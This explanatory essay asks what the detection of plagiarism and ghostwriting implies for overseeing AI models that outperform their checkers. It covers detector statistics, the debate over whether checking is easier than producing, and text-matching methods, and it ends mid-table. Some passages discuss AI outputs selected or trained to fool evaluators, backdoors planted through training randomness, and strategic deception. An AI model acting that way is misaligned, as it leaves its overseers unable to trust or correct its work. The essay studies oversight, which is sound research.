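# What the detection of plagiarism and ghostwriting shows about overseeing capable AI models

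## What does detection mean here, and how is it measured?

Plagiarism means presenting another person's words or ideas as one's own. For example, several passages of Melania Trump's speech at the 2016 Republican convention closely followed a speech Michelle Obama gave in 2008. Ghostwriting means being paid to write under another person's name. J.R. Moehringer ghostwrote Prince Harry's memoir and supposedly received a $1 million advance, according to Anderson (2026) in *What if I told you the 'AI slop' debate was over 100 years old?* Contract cheating means buying or otherwise commissioning an assignment and submitting it as one's own. In 2014, Australian journalists exposed MyMaster, a website that had supplied custom-written assignments to hundreds of students. Disputed authorship means that people disagree about who made a work. Anderson recounts a late 19th-century case in which a sculptor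 went to court to rebut the claim that an assistant had completed his sculptures. The judge made him sculpt a bust on the spot to prove that he could.

In each of these situations, a checker examines a finished piece of work to establish something the named author may prefer to hide. The checker is often no more skilled than the person who produced the work. A lecturer, for example, may be grading an essay by a professional who writes better than the lecturer does. AI developers face a similar problem when they decide whether to accept work from models that outperform them at a growing number of tasks. If people can detect plagiarism and ghostwriting by writers at least as skilled as they are, that might be some evidence that they can oversee models more capable than they are.

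*Generation* is producing a piece of work, whether a person or a model does it. *Detection* is deciding whether a piece of work has a hidden property, such as being copied, bought, AI-written or wrong. *Provenance* is who or what produced the work, and how. The *overseer* is the person or system that must decide whether to accept a model's output. The *generation-detection asymmetry* is any difference in the skill, time or money that generation and detection take. Many people assume that detection is easier, which needs to be examined separately. *Process evidence*, such as the sculptor's bust, is evidence of how work was made. Other examples are drafts, edit logs, payments, correspondence and oral examinations.

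### Who made it, is it right, and did anyone mean to mislead?

A checker may want to know who made a piece of work (its provenance), whether it is correct, or whether its maker meant to mislead. Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Anderson mentions the memoir of the American politician Kristi Noem, which indicated that she had met the North Korean dictator Kim Jong Un. Noem blamed her ghostwriter for the passage. The ghostwriter's involvement doesn't establish whether the meeting took place. A checker who knows that the passage was inaccurate still doesn't know whether the ghostwriter, Noem or anybody else intended to deceive.

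In a classroom, too, who wrote an essay is a separate question from whether it is accurate. A student can buy an accurate essay or honestly write one that is wrong. Readers tend to confuse the two questions. Anderson observes that claiming another person's words can make those words seem deceitful even when the client has paid for them and the content is true.

Detecting an intention to lie is also different from detecting a false statement. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council's review of the scientific evidence on lie detectors for the US government, notes that people under examination may believe they are lying while giving a factually true answer, or the reverse. Even a perfect detector of the intention to lie would therefore pass some false statements and flag some true ones. AI developers now test for lying and false statements separately. For example,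 Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the models in September 2026, has one section on factual hallucinations (confident statements that are false) and another on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs.

Questions of provenance, correctness and intent each call for different evidence. A single document from outside the work can settle provenance, such as the source that a plagiarist copied or an invoice from an essay-writing company. To judge correctness, the checker has to know or find out something about the subject. Intent depends on what the maker believed and wanted, which a checker can mostly only infer. Schools, journals and courts have spent most of their effort on provenance. An overseer of an AI model usually knows the provenance already and needs to assess correctness and intent.

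### Why AI developers need people to judge outputs

Developers began using human judgment to train language models because nobody could write down a formula for a good answer. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then show people alternative answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to score the kind of answer people chose more highly. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

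The preferred answer can be wrong because, as Lambert points out, it only has to beat the alternatives shown, and sometimes every answer in a comparison is wrong. If the raters cannot see an error, their choices don't train the model to avoid it. If a wrong answer looks better to them than a right one, the training pushes the model towards whatever made it look better.

RLHF matters less than it did when ChatGPT came out. Lambert describes it as one component of a longer process, which now includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked. But human judges are still needed. Anthropic engages workers through outside platforms to choose between outputs, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

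Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as how to make effective use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as how to supervise systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. The second definition suggests the comparison with ghostwriters because it concerns a gap in skill and not just a shortage of time. The overseer need not be a person. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as enabling a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably.

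Detection is only part of oversight. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight at Dagstuhl in Germany, effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. An overseer who spots a fault but cannot stop the system is therefore not overseeing it effectively. The record of plagiarism and ghostwriting bears on the first two conditions, but has little bearing on what anyone can do once a model is found to be faulty.

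### Measuring a detector

In December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, a blogger reported that a program built to recognise text from an older model, GPT-2, had done impressively on a short ChatGPT essay. *Detecting LLM-created essays*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reported a second trial, on a ChatGPT answer about cell biology, in which the program failed badly. Two trials cannot show how often such a program is right. Measuring that requires running it on many texts whose origin is already known and counting the correct results.

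Two rates come out of the count. The *sensitivity*, or true positive rate, is the share of illicit items that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate items that it wrongly flags. (Medical papers usually report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.)

Both rates start from the true status of an item and describe what the detector does with it. A teacher holding a flagged essay is in the opposite position. She has the detector's result and wants to know the status. What she needs is the *positive predictive value*, or PPV: the share of flagged items that really are illicit. It depends on the two rates and also on the *base rate*, the share of all items that are illicit. With s for the sensitivity, f for the false positive rate and p for the base rate,

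PPV = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The numerator is the share of all items that are illicit and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are legitimate but flagged, so it is the share of all items that are flagged.

Suppose a university runs a detector on 1,000 essays, and the detector has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%. These numbers are invented. The table shows the results at two base rates.

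| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit essays | 300 | 50 |
| Illicit essays flagged | 180 | 30 |
| Legitimate essays | 700 | 950 |
| Legitimate essays flagged | 70 | 95 |
| All flagged essays | 250 | 125 |
| PPV | 72% | 24% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but the share of its flags that are correct falls from nearly three in four at a base rate of 30% to one in four at 5%. This is because at 5% there are many more legitimate essays that it can flag by mistake.

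A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that an essay is illicit by s/f, which is six here, whatever the base rate. A flag raises the odds from 3:7 to 18:7 at a base rate of 30%, but only from 1:19 to 6:19 at a base rate of 5%. Flags are more often wrong than right whenever the base rate is below f/(s + f), which here is one essay in seven.

*Diagnostic tests 2* (Altman and Bland, 1994) illustrates this effect with a study of liver scans. Three quarters of the patients had an abnormal liver, and an abnormal scan was right for 231 of 263 patients, a PPV of 88%. In a group where only a quarter of patients had the abnormality, the same scan's PPV would have been 45%.

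Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism software, added a detector for AI-written text with a claimed false positive rate of about 1%. Vanderbilt's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) applied that rate to the 75,000 papers the university had submitted to Turnitin in 2022, and estimated that about 750 would have been wrongly labelled as AI-written. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, did the same for the 148,547 assessments that Washington State University ran through the detector in a single term, and estimated about 1,485 false flags. That is an upper figure for a 1% rate, because it treats every assessment as human-written. If students had used AI for a fifth of them, the number would fall to about 1,190. Neither calculation gives the positive predictive value (PPV), which also requires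 the base rate and the sensitivity.

Davis also reports that a third of the university's hearing cases about AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible", because the accuser had submitted the detector's output without supporting evidence. Some of those students may well have used AI, so this third is not a false positive rate.

### Thresholds and AUROC

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold flags more illicit items but also more legitimate ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off across all thresholds. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004) defines it as a plot of sensitivity against the false positive rate. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the *AUROC*. This is the probability that the detector scores a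 random illicit item above a random legitimate one, an interpretation that *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) sets out for medical images. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The AUROC compares one illicit item with one legitimate item, so it does not change with the base rate. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors across studies, but it also means that the AUROC cannot be used to judge how far to trust a flag.

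The National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, using a polygraph with an accuracy index (the area under the ROC curve) of 0.90, which is higher than its committee thought a real polygraph could achieve. With the threshold set to catch 8 of the 10 spies, the test also flags 1,598 loyal employees, so only about one in 200 of the people flagged is a spy. A stricter threshold cuts the false alarms to 39, but then 8 of the 10 spies pass. The stricter test classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, but declaring everyone loyal would classify 99.9% correctly.

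### Why results in use are worse than results in studies

A low base rate alone can cause a detector that did well in a study to produce many false accusations in practice. A study that tests equal numbers of illicit and legitimate items has a base rate of 50%, and few classrooms or workplaces have a rate near that. Sensitivity and the false positive rate also tend to get worse outside the study. The National Research Council judged that the 57 studies it used almost certainly overstated the polygraph's accuracy, in part because examinees, examiners and circumstances vary much less in a laboratory than in the field. An overall false positive rate can also hide differences between groups. Davis notes that some studies of AI detectors found higher false positive rates than Turnitin claims, especially for students who are neurodivergent or speak English as a second language.

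*Adaptation* is a change in how work is produced, whether deliberate or caused by training, that makes a detector miss it. Examinees can alter their breathing or heart rate during a polygraph test, and students can run AI-written text through programs that make it look human-written. If a test's sensitivity was measured on people who weren't trying to evade it, the figure may be far too high for people who are.

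Studies of real cases have a different weakness. Often nobody knows the truth independently of the test. The committee found this problem in field research on the polygraph, and it is at least as serious for ghostwriting, where cases that nobody suspects never enter the statistics. A list of exposed cases shows that detection is possible, but it can't be used to calculate sensitivity, because the number of undetected cases is unknown.

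Doctors who use an imperfect test for screening can often follow a positive result with a more accurate one. If the university in the example applied a second test with the same two rates to the 125 essays flagged at the 5% base rate, the test would flag 18 of the 30 illicit essays and between 9 and 10 of the 95 legitimate ones, raising the PPV from 24% to about 65%. This works only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. A second program that looks for the same features of style would tend to flag the same innocent students again, whereas a conversation with the student about the essay draws on different evidence. Adding a second test also means that more illicit work is missed, and in the example the university ends up catching 18 of the original 50 illicit essays.

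## Is checking work easier than producing it?

When a language model writes a whole code base, a human reviewer will probably miss some of the bugs. But if a second model identifies a faulty line and an input that makes it fail, the reviewer can easily confirm the bug. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, uses this example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) to support the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. If judging an output takes less skill than producing it, people may be able to oversee models that outperform them.

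Leike gave more examples in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Companies assess their employees in far less time than the employees spend working. If those assessments were uninformative, promotions and firings would be close to random.

Leike's most precise evidence comes from an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. By his estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. The committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time if each accepted a quarter of the papers, which is close to the conference's usual rate. Two committees can also agree on a paper that is wrong.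 Leike claims only that checking seems easier than producing when the task is to write a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

### The analogy with NP

Leike also appeals to computer science. For example, finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the number. Trying every possible divisor of a 600-digit number could take around 10^300 divisions, while a computer can check an answer by multiplying in a fraction of a second. Much faster factoring methods exist, but widely used encryption has long relied on even those being too slow.

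Factoring belongs to NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Here "quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would not by itself show that factoring is one of those problems.

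John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that the analogy assumes what it is supposed to show. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Believing that P and NP differ therefore means believing that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check. That belief gives no reason to expect checking to be easy in the first place.

His counterexample is the halting problem. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since a single instruction to print a word is enough, but no method can decide, for every program, whether that program halts. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever".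 Whichever answer the checker gives about this program is wrong. The proof depends on a producer who has access to the checker and builds something to defeat it, which resembles the situation of a model that developers train against human approval.

An overseer, though, only has to judge the program in front of her, not every possible program, and she can reject it if she doesn't understand it. Suppose she asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops when it finds one. She may be unable to tell whether it halts, but she can ask for a simpler program. The halting problem would threaten oversight only if a model could produce particular outputs more easily than a person could judge them. The theorem about halting doesn't show that a model would find such outputs or that a person would accept them.

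Sending work back helps only when the overseer knows that she is unsure, so it doesn't help with a program that seems certain to halt but doesn't. Asking for simple work also means that she will reject some correct work that she can't follow.

### Choosing an instance and being handed one

Wentworth's example compares two different tasks, since the producer can write any halting program it likes but the checker must judge whatever program it is given. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth's later post on how his views differ from those of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes the same difference in ordinary programming. Writing code can be easier than checking it, the commenter argues, because writers can stick to techniques they understand, while reviewers may encounter ones they don't.

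Leike's own exceptions are things that are easy to produce but hard to check. People sign their names easily, but it is hard to tell whether a squiggle is a particular person's signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

A producer who wants to hide a flaw can choose where to put it, so the checker has to search the whole work. Leike mentions that somebody who controls only the randomness used in training a model can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input sets off. An evaluator who has never heard of this trick would read the training code and miss it. Leike adds that an evaluator can't safely run code that might be malicious, so rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

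Checking becomes easier than producing again once somebody points to the flaw, as in Leike's example of the bug. In software, a person who claims to have found a security hole can even settle any dispute by using it to break in. Other fields have no such demonstration. A juror may hear one lawyer expose a hole in the other's argument and still be unable to tell which of them is right. Confirming the ten bugs that an assistant points out also does not show that there are no others.

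### "Easier" and "easy"

Wentworth argues in a post that people are bad at checking even the things they buy. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as a keyboard or a chair, he would find avoidable flaws that affect his life but that he had never noticed. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers overlook. He expects the same problem in alignment research if people delegate it to AI.

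One commenter answered that this shows only that checking isn't easy, while the disputed claim is that it's easier than producing. A hidden fault in a refrigerator counts against that claim only if building a better refrigerator would take less effort than noticing the fault. Replying to a similar criticism, Wentworth argued that if people's survival depends on a system having one property they can't check, being able to check everything else doesn't help. Strategic deception is one of his examples.

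Both points seem right, but they concern different questions. Someone who delegates work to save time benefits whenever checking the work takes less time than doing it. If safety depends on the work, the check must also catch the faults that matter, and it can miss them even when it takes a thousandth of the time the work would.

Wentworth also gives cases in which checking is hard for reasons other than computing time. Nobody can write down an exact test of which refrigerator best serves a buyer's long-term values. If 100 people each build one part of a product and it fails on launch, the person who made one connector may never find out whether that part was at fault. Comparisons with NP help little here because they assume an exact statement of what counts as a solution.

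### Selecting work that pleases the evaluator

Leike proposed applying the principle through a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system good enough at alignment research to help people solve the rest of the problem. People would evaluate the system's research instead of doing all the research themselves. In the discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Wentworth objected that optimising for research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. He argued that evaluation is no easier than generation where Goodhart's law is the main problem.

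Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied that this depends on the field. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists recognise good work far more easily than they produce it, and he placed alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth answered that those fields have robust formulations of the things they study, and that alignment doesn't yet. Christiano thought that recognising a robust formulation can be difficult, but is still easier than inventing one.

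Another participant offered a calculation with invented numbers. If 2^200 possible documents would look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of those would actually work, a promising proposal picked at random would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of working. Selecting harder for a promising appearance wouldn't improve those odds, so something else has to push the system towards the truth. More time for evaluation would reduce the number of persuasive documents, but the participant guessed that 2^150 would remain even if Christiano thought for five years.

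Wentworth argued similarly that being good is a constraint on top of looking good, and that each extra constraint cuts the number of possible documents exponentially. Christiano objected that the argument applies equally to people, and would imply that nearly everything a human researcher writes to look like good alignment work is persuasive but bad, which he thought only partly true. Producers don't pick documents at random. He thought that fooling an evaluator is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but that good work quickly becomes the easier option as the evaluation gets longer and includes well-informed critics.

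Wentworth answered that people who write their own proposals can see how they arrived at them, and so can trust the process as well as the result. An audience can get some of the same benefit when a researcher explains their thinking, because a whole train of thought is harder for a person to fake than a conclusion. He doubted this would carry over to an AI whose thinking may be very unlike ours. In plagiarism terms, he was saying that readers of human research rely on process evidence without noticing it.

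Leike, who also took part, agreed with a good deal of this. He thought people would probably accept some bad proposals, and expected that they would eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. He put his hope in a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He also pointed out that if evaluation is no easier than generation, human alignment research is in trouble too, because whoever finds a solution won't be able to convince anyone else of it. Another participant thought people were more likely to make the opposite error and accept informal arguments too readily, as the history of cryptography shows. Learning to recognise a secure cipher took perhaps ten times as much work as designing AES, a widely used one. The work of checking therefore includes learning what to check for,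 which can be most of the work in a young field.

### Three properties of a good verifier

The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano is partly about how selection affects an evaluator's mistakes, which researchers can test on a small scale. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists three properties that a verifier should have. It should be sound, meaning that its acceptances track the truth. Checking a candidate should take far less work than generating one. The verifier should also be robust under optimisation, so that a producer trained against it cannot systematically win its approval for false claims.

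A *sound check* never accepts a wrong answer. A proof checker applied to a correctly stated theorem is sound, and this makes it robust, because optimisation cannot get a false proof past it. Human judgment has no such guarantee. It may be accurate on ordinary work but stop being accurate once the producer adapts to it. Reddy M and Karmakar think that verifiers with all three properties exist only in formal domains, where a proof checker, the execution of a program or the rules of a game can decide whether an answer is correct.

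The main demonstration used 60 tasks, each with a hidden target program made of four simple operations on whole numbers, such as adding one or squaring. A candidate program's true score was the share of eight examples on which its output matched the target's. The demonstration compared two ways of choosing the best of N candidates. The first ran every candidate and counted the matches. The second used a simple statistical model, trained on 1,000 scored programs, to predict each candidate's score from which operations it contained, without running it.

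With a single candidate, the average true score was 0.08 for both methods. With 2,048 candidates, choosing by running the programs raised it to 0.83. The true scores of the statistical model's choices rose until there were about 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10, although the model's predicted scores kept rising. In a larger version, with around ten billion possible programs, the true scores levelled off instead of falling.

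These are toy problems, and the statistical model is a much cruder judge than a person. But Reddy M and Karmakar also tested language models as judges of code. As the number of candidates grew, a weak judge did worse compared with running the code, while a stronger judge held up significantly better. They also prompted another model to write code that would inflate the judge's ratings, but the model failed to do so. Choosing the honest attempts that the judge rated highest still produced a gap of 0.53 between the judge's ratings and the results of running the code. Selection can therefore favour work that fools an evaluator even when no producer is trying to fool it.

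A simple model shows when selection is harmful. Suppose that true quality and the evaluator's score both follow normal distributions, with correlation ρ between them. If M is the highest score to expect among N candidates, in standard deviations above the average, then the expected true quality of the top-scoring candidate is

ρ × M

An evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 gets half the improvement of a perfect one, and the improvement still grows with N. Purely random errors slow progress but don't reverse it. Quality falls as selection gets stronger only if the errors follow a pattern, so that the highest scores go disproportionately to candidates that exploit it. Wentworth's worry applies to evaluators with errors of that kind. The stronger judge's better performance also gives some support to Christiano's reply that the evaluator's skill matters.

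### Bounded and unbounded checks

Osano (2026) argues in *Ascertaining Learning* that how much of their mathematics university students can safely hand over to AI depends on what they can check. Some checks are bounded, meaning that they confirm an answer with little effort and without reconstructing the work behind it. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix A is a non-zero vector v that satisfies Av = λv for some number λ. Finding one can take a page of algebra, but a single multiplication is enough to check a candidate. If the rows of A are (2, 1) and (1, 2), multiplying A by the vector (1, 1) gives (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with λ = 3.

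Not every bounded check is sound. Another of Osano's examples is checking that a probability lies between 0 and 1. This rules out an answer of 1.3, but 0.4 passes whether or not it is correct.

Other checks are open-ended. For example, a student who has to decide whether a population is growing exponentially or will level off cannot check the answer by substituting it into an equation. According to Osano, checking such work takes about as much competence as doing it, and often more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. A checker with that competence can always redo the work and compare the results, but someone overseeing a model more capable than they are may not be able to.

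The form of the work can affect whether a check is bounded. Osano treats checking whether a proof step is valid as unbounded, and notes that undergraduates are often poor at it. If someone writes the same proof in a formal language, a program can check every step. A person then only has to check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction within alignment research. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating work they can test with experiments or check with formal methods, which includes most of the natural sciences and mathematics. He thinks their record is weaker for conceptual work, such as philosophy and futurism, which they mostly have to evaluate by thinking about it. He is fairly optimistic about evaluating alignment research that consists of experiments on models. He suggests automating that research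 first and using the results to find better ways of evaluating the conceptual part.

Carlsmith's line differs slightly from Osano's. A student can't check today whether a population will level off without understanding population growth, but in ten years anyone will be able to look at the numbers. An experiment can therefore replace an unbounded check with a bounded one, if the overseer can wait and a wrong answer does no serious harm in the meantime. Carlsmith notes that if the case for a system's safety is flawed, there may be no second chance.

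He also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence from a superintelligent suspect, who could easily invent it. An overseer who judges a model by standards that work for people may therefore trust it too much, because good writing or reasoning is weaker evidence when its producer can easily imitate quality.

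### Do models check better than they generate?

Leike's hope depends on AI assistants that help people evaluate work, so it matters whether models are better at checking than at producing. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. The gap in factoring is computational. A model has an aesthetic gap when it prefers better writing than it can produce, and a factual gap when it can recognise a fact but can't recall it.

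To study the factual gap, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. They then asked each model to state the fact ("What is the cure?") and to accept or reject a proposed answer. Every model learned to verify a fact before it could generate it. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more gradually and stayed higher. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on real stock prices and basketball scores that were neither very obscure nor very widely reported.

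This gap gives limited support to the general principle, because a model only has to choose between yes and no to verify a fact, but has to pick the right words from its whole vocabulary to generate it. Recognising the name of a cure is also very different from judging a long argument written by a more capable author.

A model can even be worse at checking an answer than at producing it. Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to each invented fact and trained the models on the revised sentences. The models began to give the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. The revised sentences never stated that the old answer had become false, and ordinary news about a change often doesn't either. A developer who used such a model to check other systems could find that it approves outdated claims it would no longer make itself.

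## Why is copied text comparatively easy to catch?

A lecturer who suspects that a student copied a passage can settle the question by finding the original. Comparing the two texts takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of the subject, so it is a bounded check in Osano's sense. Finding the original is harder, because it could be any of millions of documents. Programs are very good at finding it when the student kept the original wording. They are less good at it when the student reworded the text, and they often fail when the student copied only the idea.

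### How text matching works

*Text matching* means finding passages that a document shares with others in a collection. Programs turn each document into a set of numbers and compare those sets, because comparing every pair of passages would take far too long.

The program first removes irrelevant differences in capitalization, spacing and punctuation. In computer code, it may also replace every variable name with the same letter, so a student can't hide a copy by renaming the variables. It then splits the text into overlapping runs of k characters, called k-grams. The first run starts at the first character, the second at the second character, and so on. Some programs use runs of k words instead. A hash function turns each run into a number. Identical runs always produce the same number, and different runs almost never do.

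A document has nearly as many k-grams as characters, so an index of all the hashes would be much larger than the documents. The program keeps only some of the hashes, called fingerprints, and records which documents contain each one. To check a new document, it computes that document's fingerprints and looks them up in the index.

The choice of which hashes to keep matters. Keeping every fiftieth hash fails because adding one character to the start of a copy shifts all the positions. Keeping every hash divisible by 50 solves that problem but can leave long gaps. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken tried this on 500,000 web pages in *Winnowing* (2003) and found a stretch of almost 30,000 characters in which no hash was kept, so text copied from that stretch would not have produced a match.

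Their own method, winnowing, slides a window along the list of hashes, w hashes at a time, and keeps the smallest hash in each window. If two hashes tie, it keeps the one further to the right. This guarantees that the program will find any passage that two documents share if the passage has at least

w + k − 1

characters. A passage of that length contains exactly w k-grams, so its hashes fill one window. The same window appears in both documents, and the smallest hash in it is the same in both.

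Schleimer and colleagues illustrate the method with the phrase "A do run run run, a do run run", using k-grams of five characters (k = 5) and windows of four hashes (w = 4). Without spaces and punctuation, the phrase becomes adorunrunrunadorunrun. The first five k-grams are adoru, dorun, orunr, runru and unrun, and their invented hashes are 77, 74, 42, 17 and 98. The first window contains 77, 74, 42 and 17, so the program keeps the smallest, 17. The second window contains 74, 42, 17 and 98. Its smallest hash is the same 17, so the program adds no new fingerprint. The program keeps five fingerprints from the phrase's 17 k-grams.

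Suppose another document contains "we do run, run fast", which becomes wedorunrunfast. The longest passage it shares with the first document is dorunrun, which has exactly the guaranteed length of eight characters. Its four k-grams have the hashes 74, 42, 17 and 98, so the program keeps 17 for this document too, and the index lookup finds the match.

Winnowing also keeps few hashes. When the window moves one step, the old and new positions together cover w + 1 hashes. The program needs a new fingerprint only if the smallest of these is at one of the two ends, which happens with probability 2/(w + 1) if the hashes are random. With w = 100, it should keep about 2% of the hashes, and it did so on the web pages. Schleimer and colleagues proved that any method that chooses each window's hash by looking only at that window must keep a fraction of at least 1.5/(w + 1).

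"Winnowing: Local Algorithms for Document Fingerprinting" reports several years of experience with MOSS, a widely used service that compares students' programming assignments. False positives seemed not to exist, and the few reports of missed matches turned out to be bugs or user errors. This is a very good record for finding shared text, but shared text isn't always plagiarism. A person still has to decide whether a match is a quotation, permitted teamwork or a copy. The method guarantees finding only sufficiently long matches, so it can miss a copy with frequent small changes. In the web experiments, it ignored matches shorter than 50 characters, or about ten English words, so changing every tenth word would usually leave nothing to match.

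### Finding the source and marking the passages

Much of the evidence about reworded copies comes from PAN, a series of workshops that runs contests in text forensics. *Overview of the 6th International Competition on Plagiarism Detection* (Potthast, Hagen and colleagues, 2014) divides the work into three steps. *Source retrieval* picks a few likely sources from a very large collection. *Text alignment* compares the suspicious document with each of these and marks the passages that correspond. The last step cleans up the results for a person to inspect.

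The first contests covered the whole process, but the teams skipped the search and compared every pair of documents, even when there were tens of thousands. Nobody can do that with the web, so in 2012 the organisers made source retrieval a separate task. They had 27 writers produce long essays by reusing web pages they found with a search engine, and contestants' programs had to find the same pages in a collection that included half a billion pages in English. A typical program split an essay into chunks, chose a few distinctive words or phrases from each, and sent them to a search engine. The organisers counted queries and downloads as well as correct results, because search companies charge for automated use.

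For text alignment, PAN uses a score called plagdet, which Potthast, Stein and colleagues (2010) defined in *An Evaluation Framework for Plagiarism Detection*. It starts from *recall*, which is another name for sensitivity, and *precision*, which is another name for the positive predictive value. Here both measure how much of the text a program marked correctly. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

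Some programs report one copied passage as several fragments, which a person then has to piece together. Granularity is the average number of detections for each case that the program finds, and it reduces the score:

plagdet = F1 / log2(1 + granularity)

A program with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.69. If it reports each case once, the granularity is 1 and plagdet is also 0.69. If it reports each case in three pieces, plagdet falls to 0.34.

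In the 2014 contest, most text alignment programs had a plagdet score above 0.8, while the best F1 score for source retrieval was 0.47. The scores are not strictly comparable because the tasks used different data, but comparing two texts seems to have been much easier than finding the right text to compare.

Both tasks use plagiarism that the organisers commissioned or generated. Potthast and colleagues explain that the real cases that can be collected are skewed towards easily detected ones. For the 2010 contest they paid 907 people 50 cents a task to rewrite passages, and generated many more cases with a program that shuffled words or replaced them with related ones. This let the organisers measure recall, but it doesn't show whether people with a degree or a career at stake disguise their copying better than people earning 50 cents a task.

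### Text reworded by a model

PAN stopped running its main plagiarism task after 2015 and revived it in 2025 because language models had made rewording almost effortless. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe et al., 2025) describes a set of 78,038 pairs of scientific papers. In about 54,000 pairs, the organisers replaced paragraphs in one paper with paragraphs from the other that a language model had reworded. In another 19,000, a model reworded some of one paper's own paragraphs, which PAN did not count as plagiarism. The remaining pairs were unchanged.

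The organisers ran a program from the 2012 contest that looks for overlapping sequences of words. Its recall was 0.08 when they weighted cases by length and 0.05 when they counted every case equally. They also tried matching by meaning, using embedding models, which turn passages with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The best of these models, Linq, found most of the plagiarism (recall of 0.82 or 0.83, depending on the weighting), but around half of what it flagged was innocent (precision of 0.58 or 0.45).

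Matching by meaning makes it hard to distinguish a copy from an independent text on the same subject. The organisers had paired papers on similar topics, so even the original paragraphs resembled each other. Another embedding model, based on Llama, flagged reworded paragraphs that were not plagiarised about twice as often as plagiarised ones.

The organisers then ran the programs on an older set of plagiarism cases. (The overview's abstract dates this set to 2015, but its tables and discussion identify it as the 2012 data.) The table gives the length-weighted results on both sets for three of the four teams, leaving out the fourth because its program didn't run on the older data.

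| | 2025 recall | 2025 precision | 2025 plagdet | 2012 recall | 2012 precision | 2012 plagdet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (2012 program) | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Linq embeddings | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Team foshan-university | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Team chi-zi-zhi-xin-dui | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
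| Team jrluo | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

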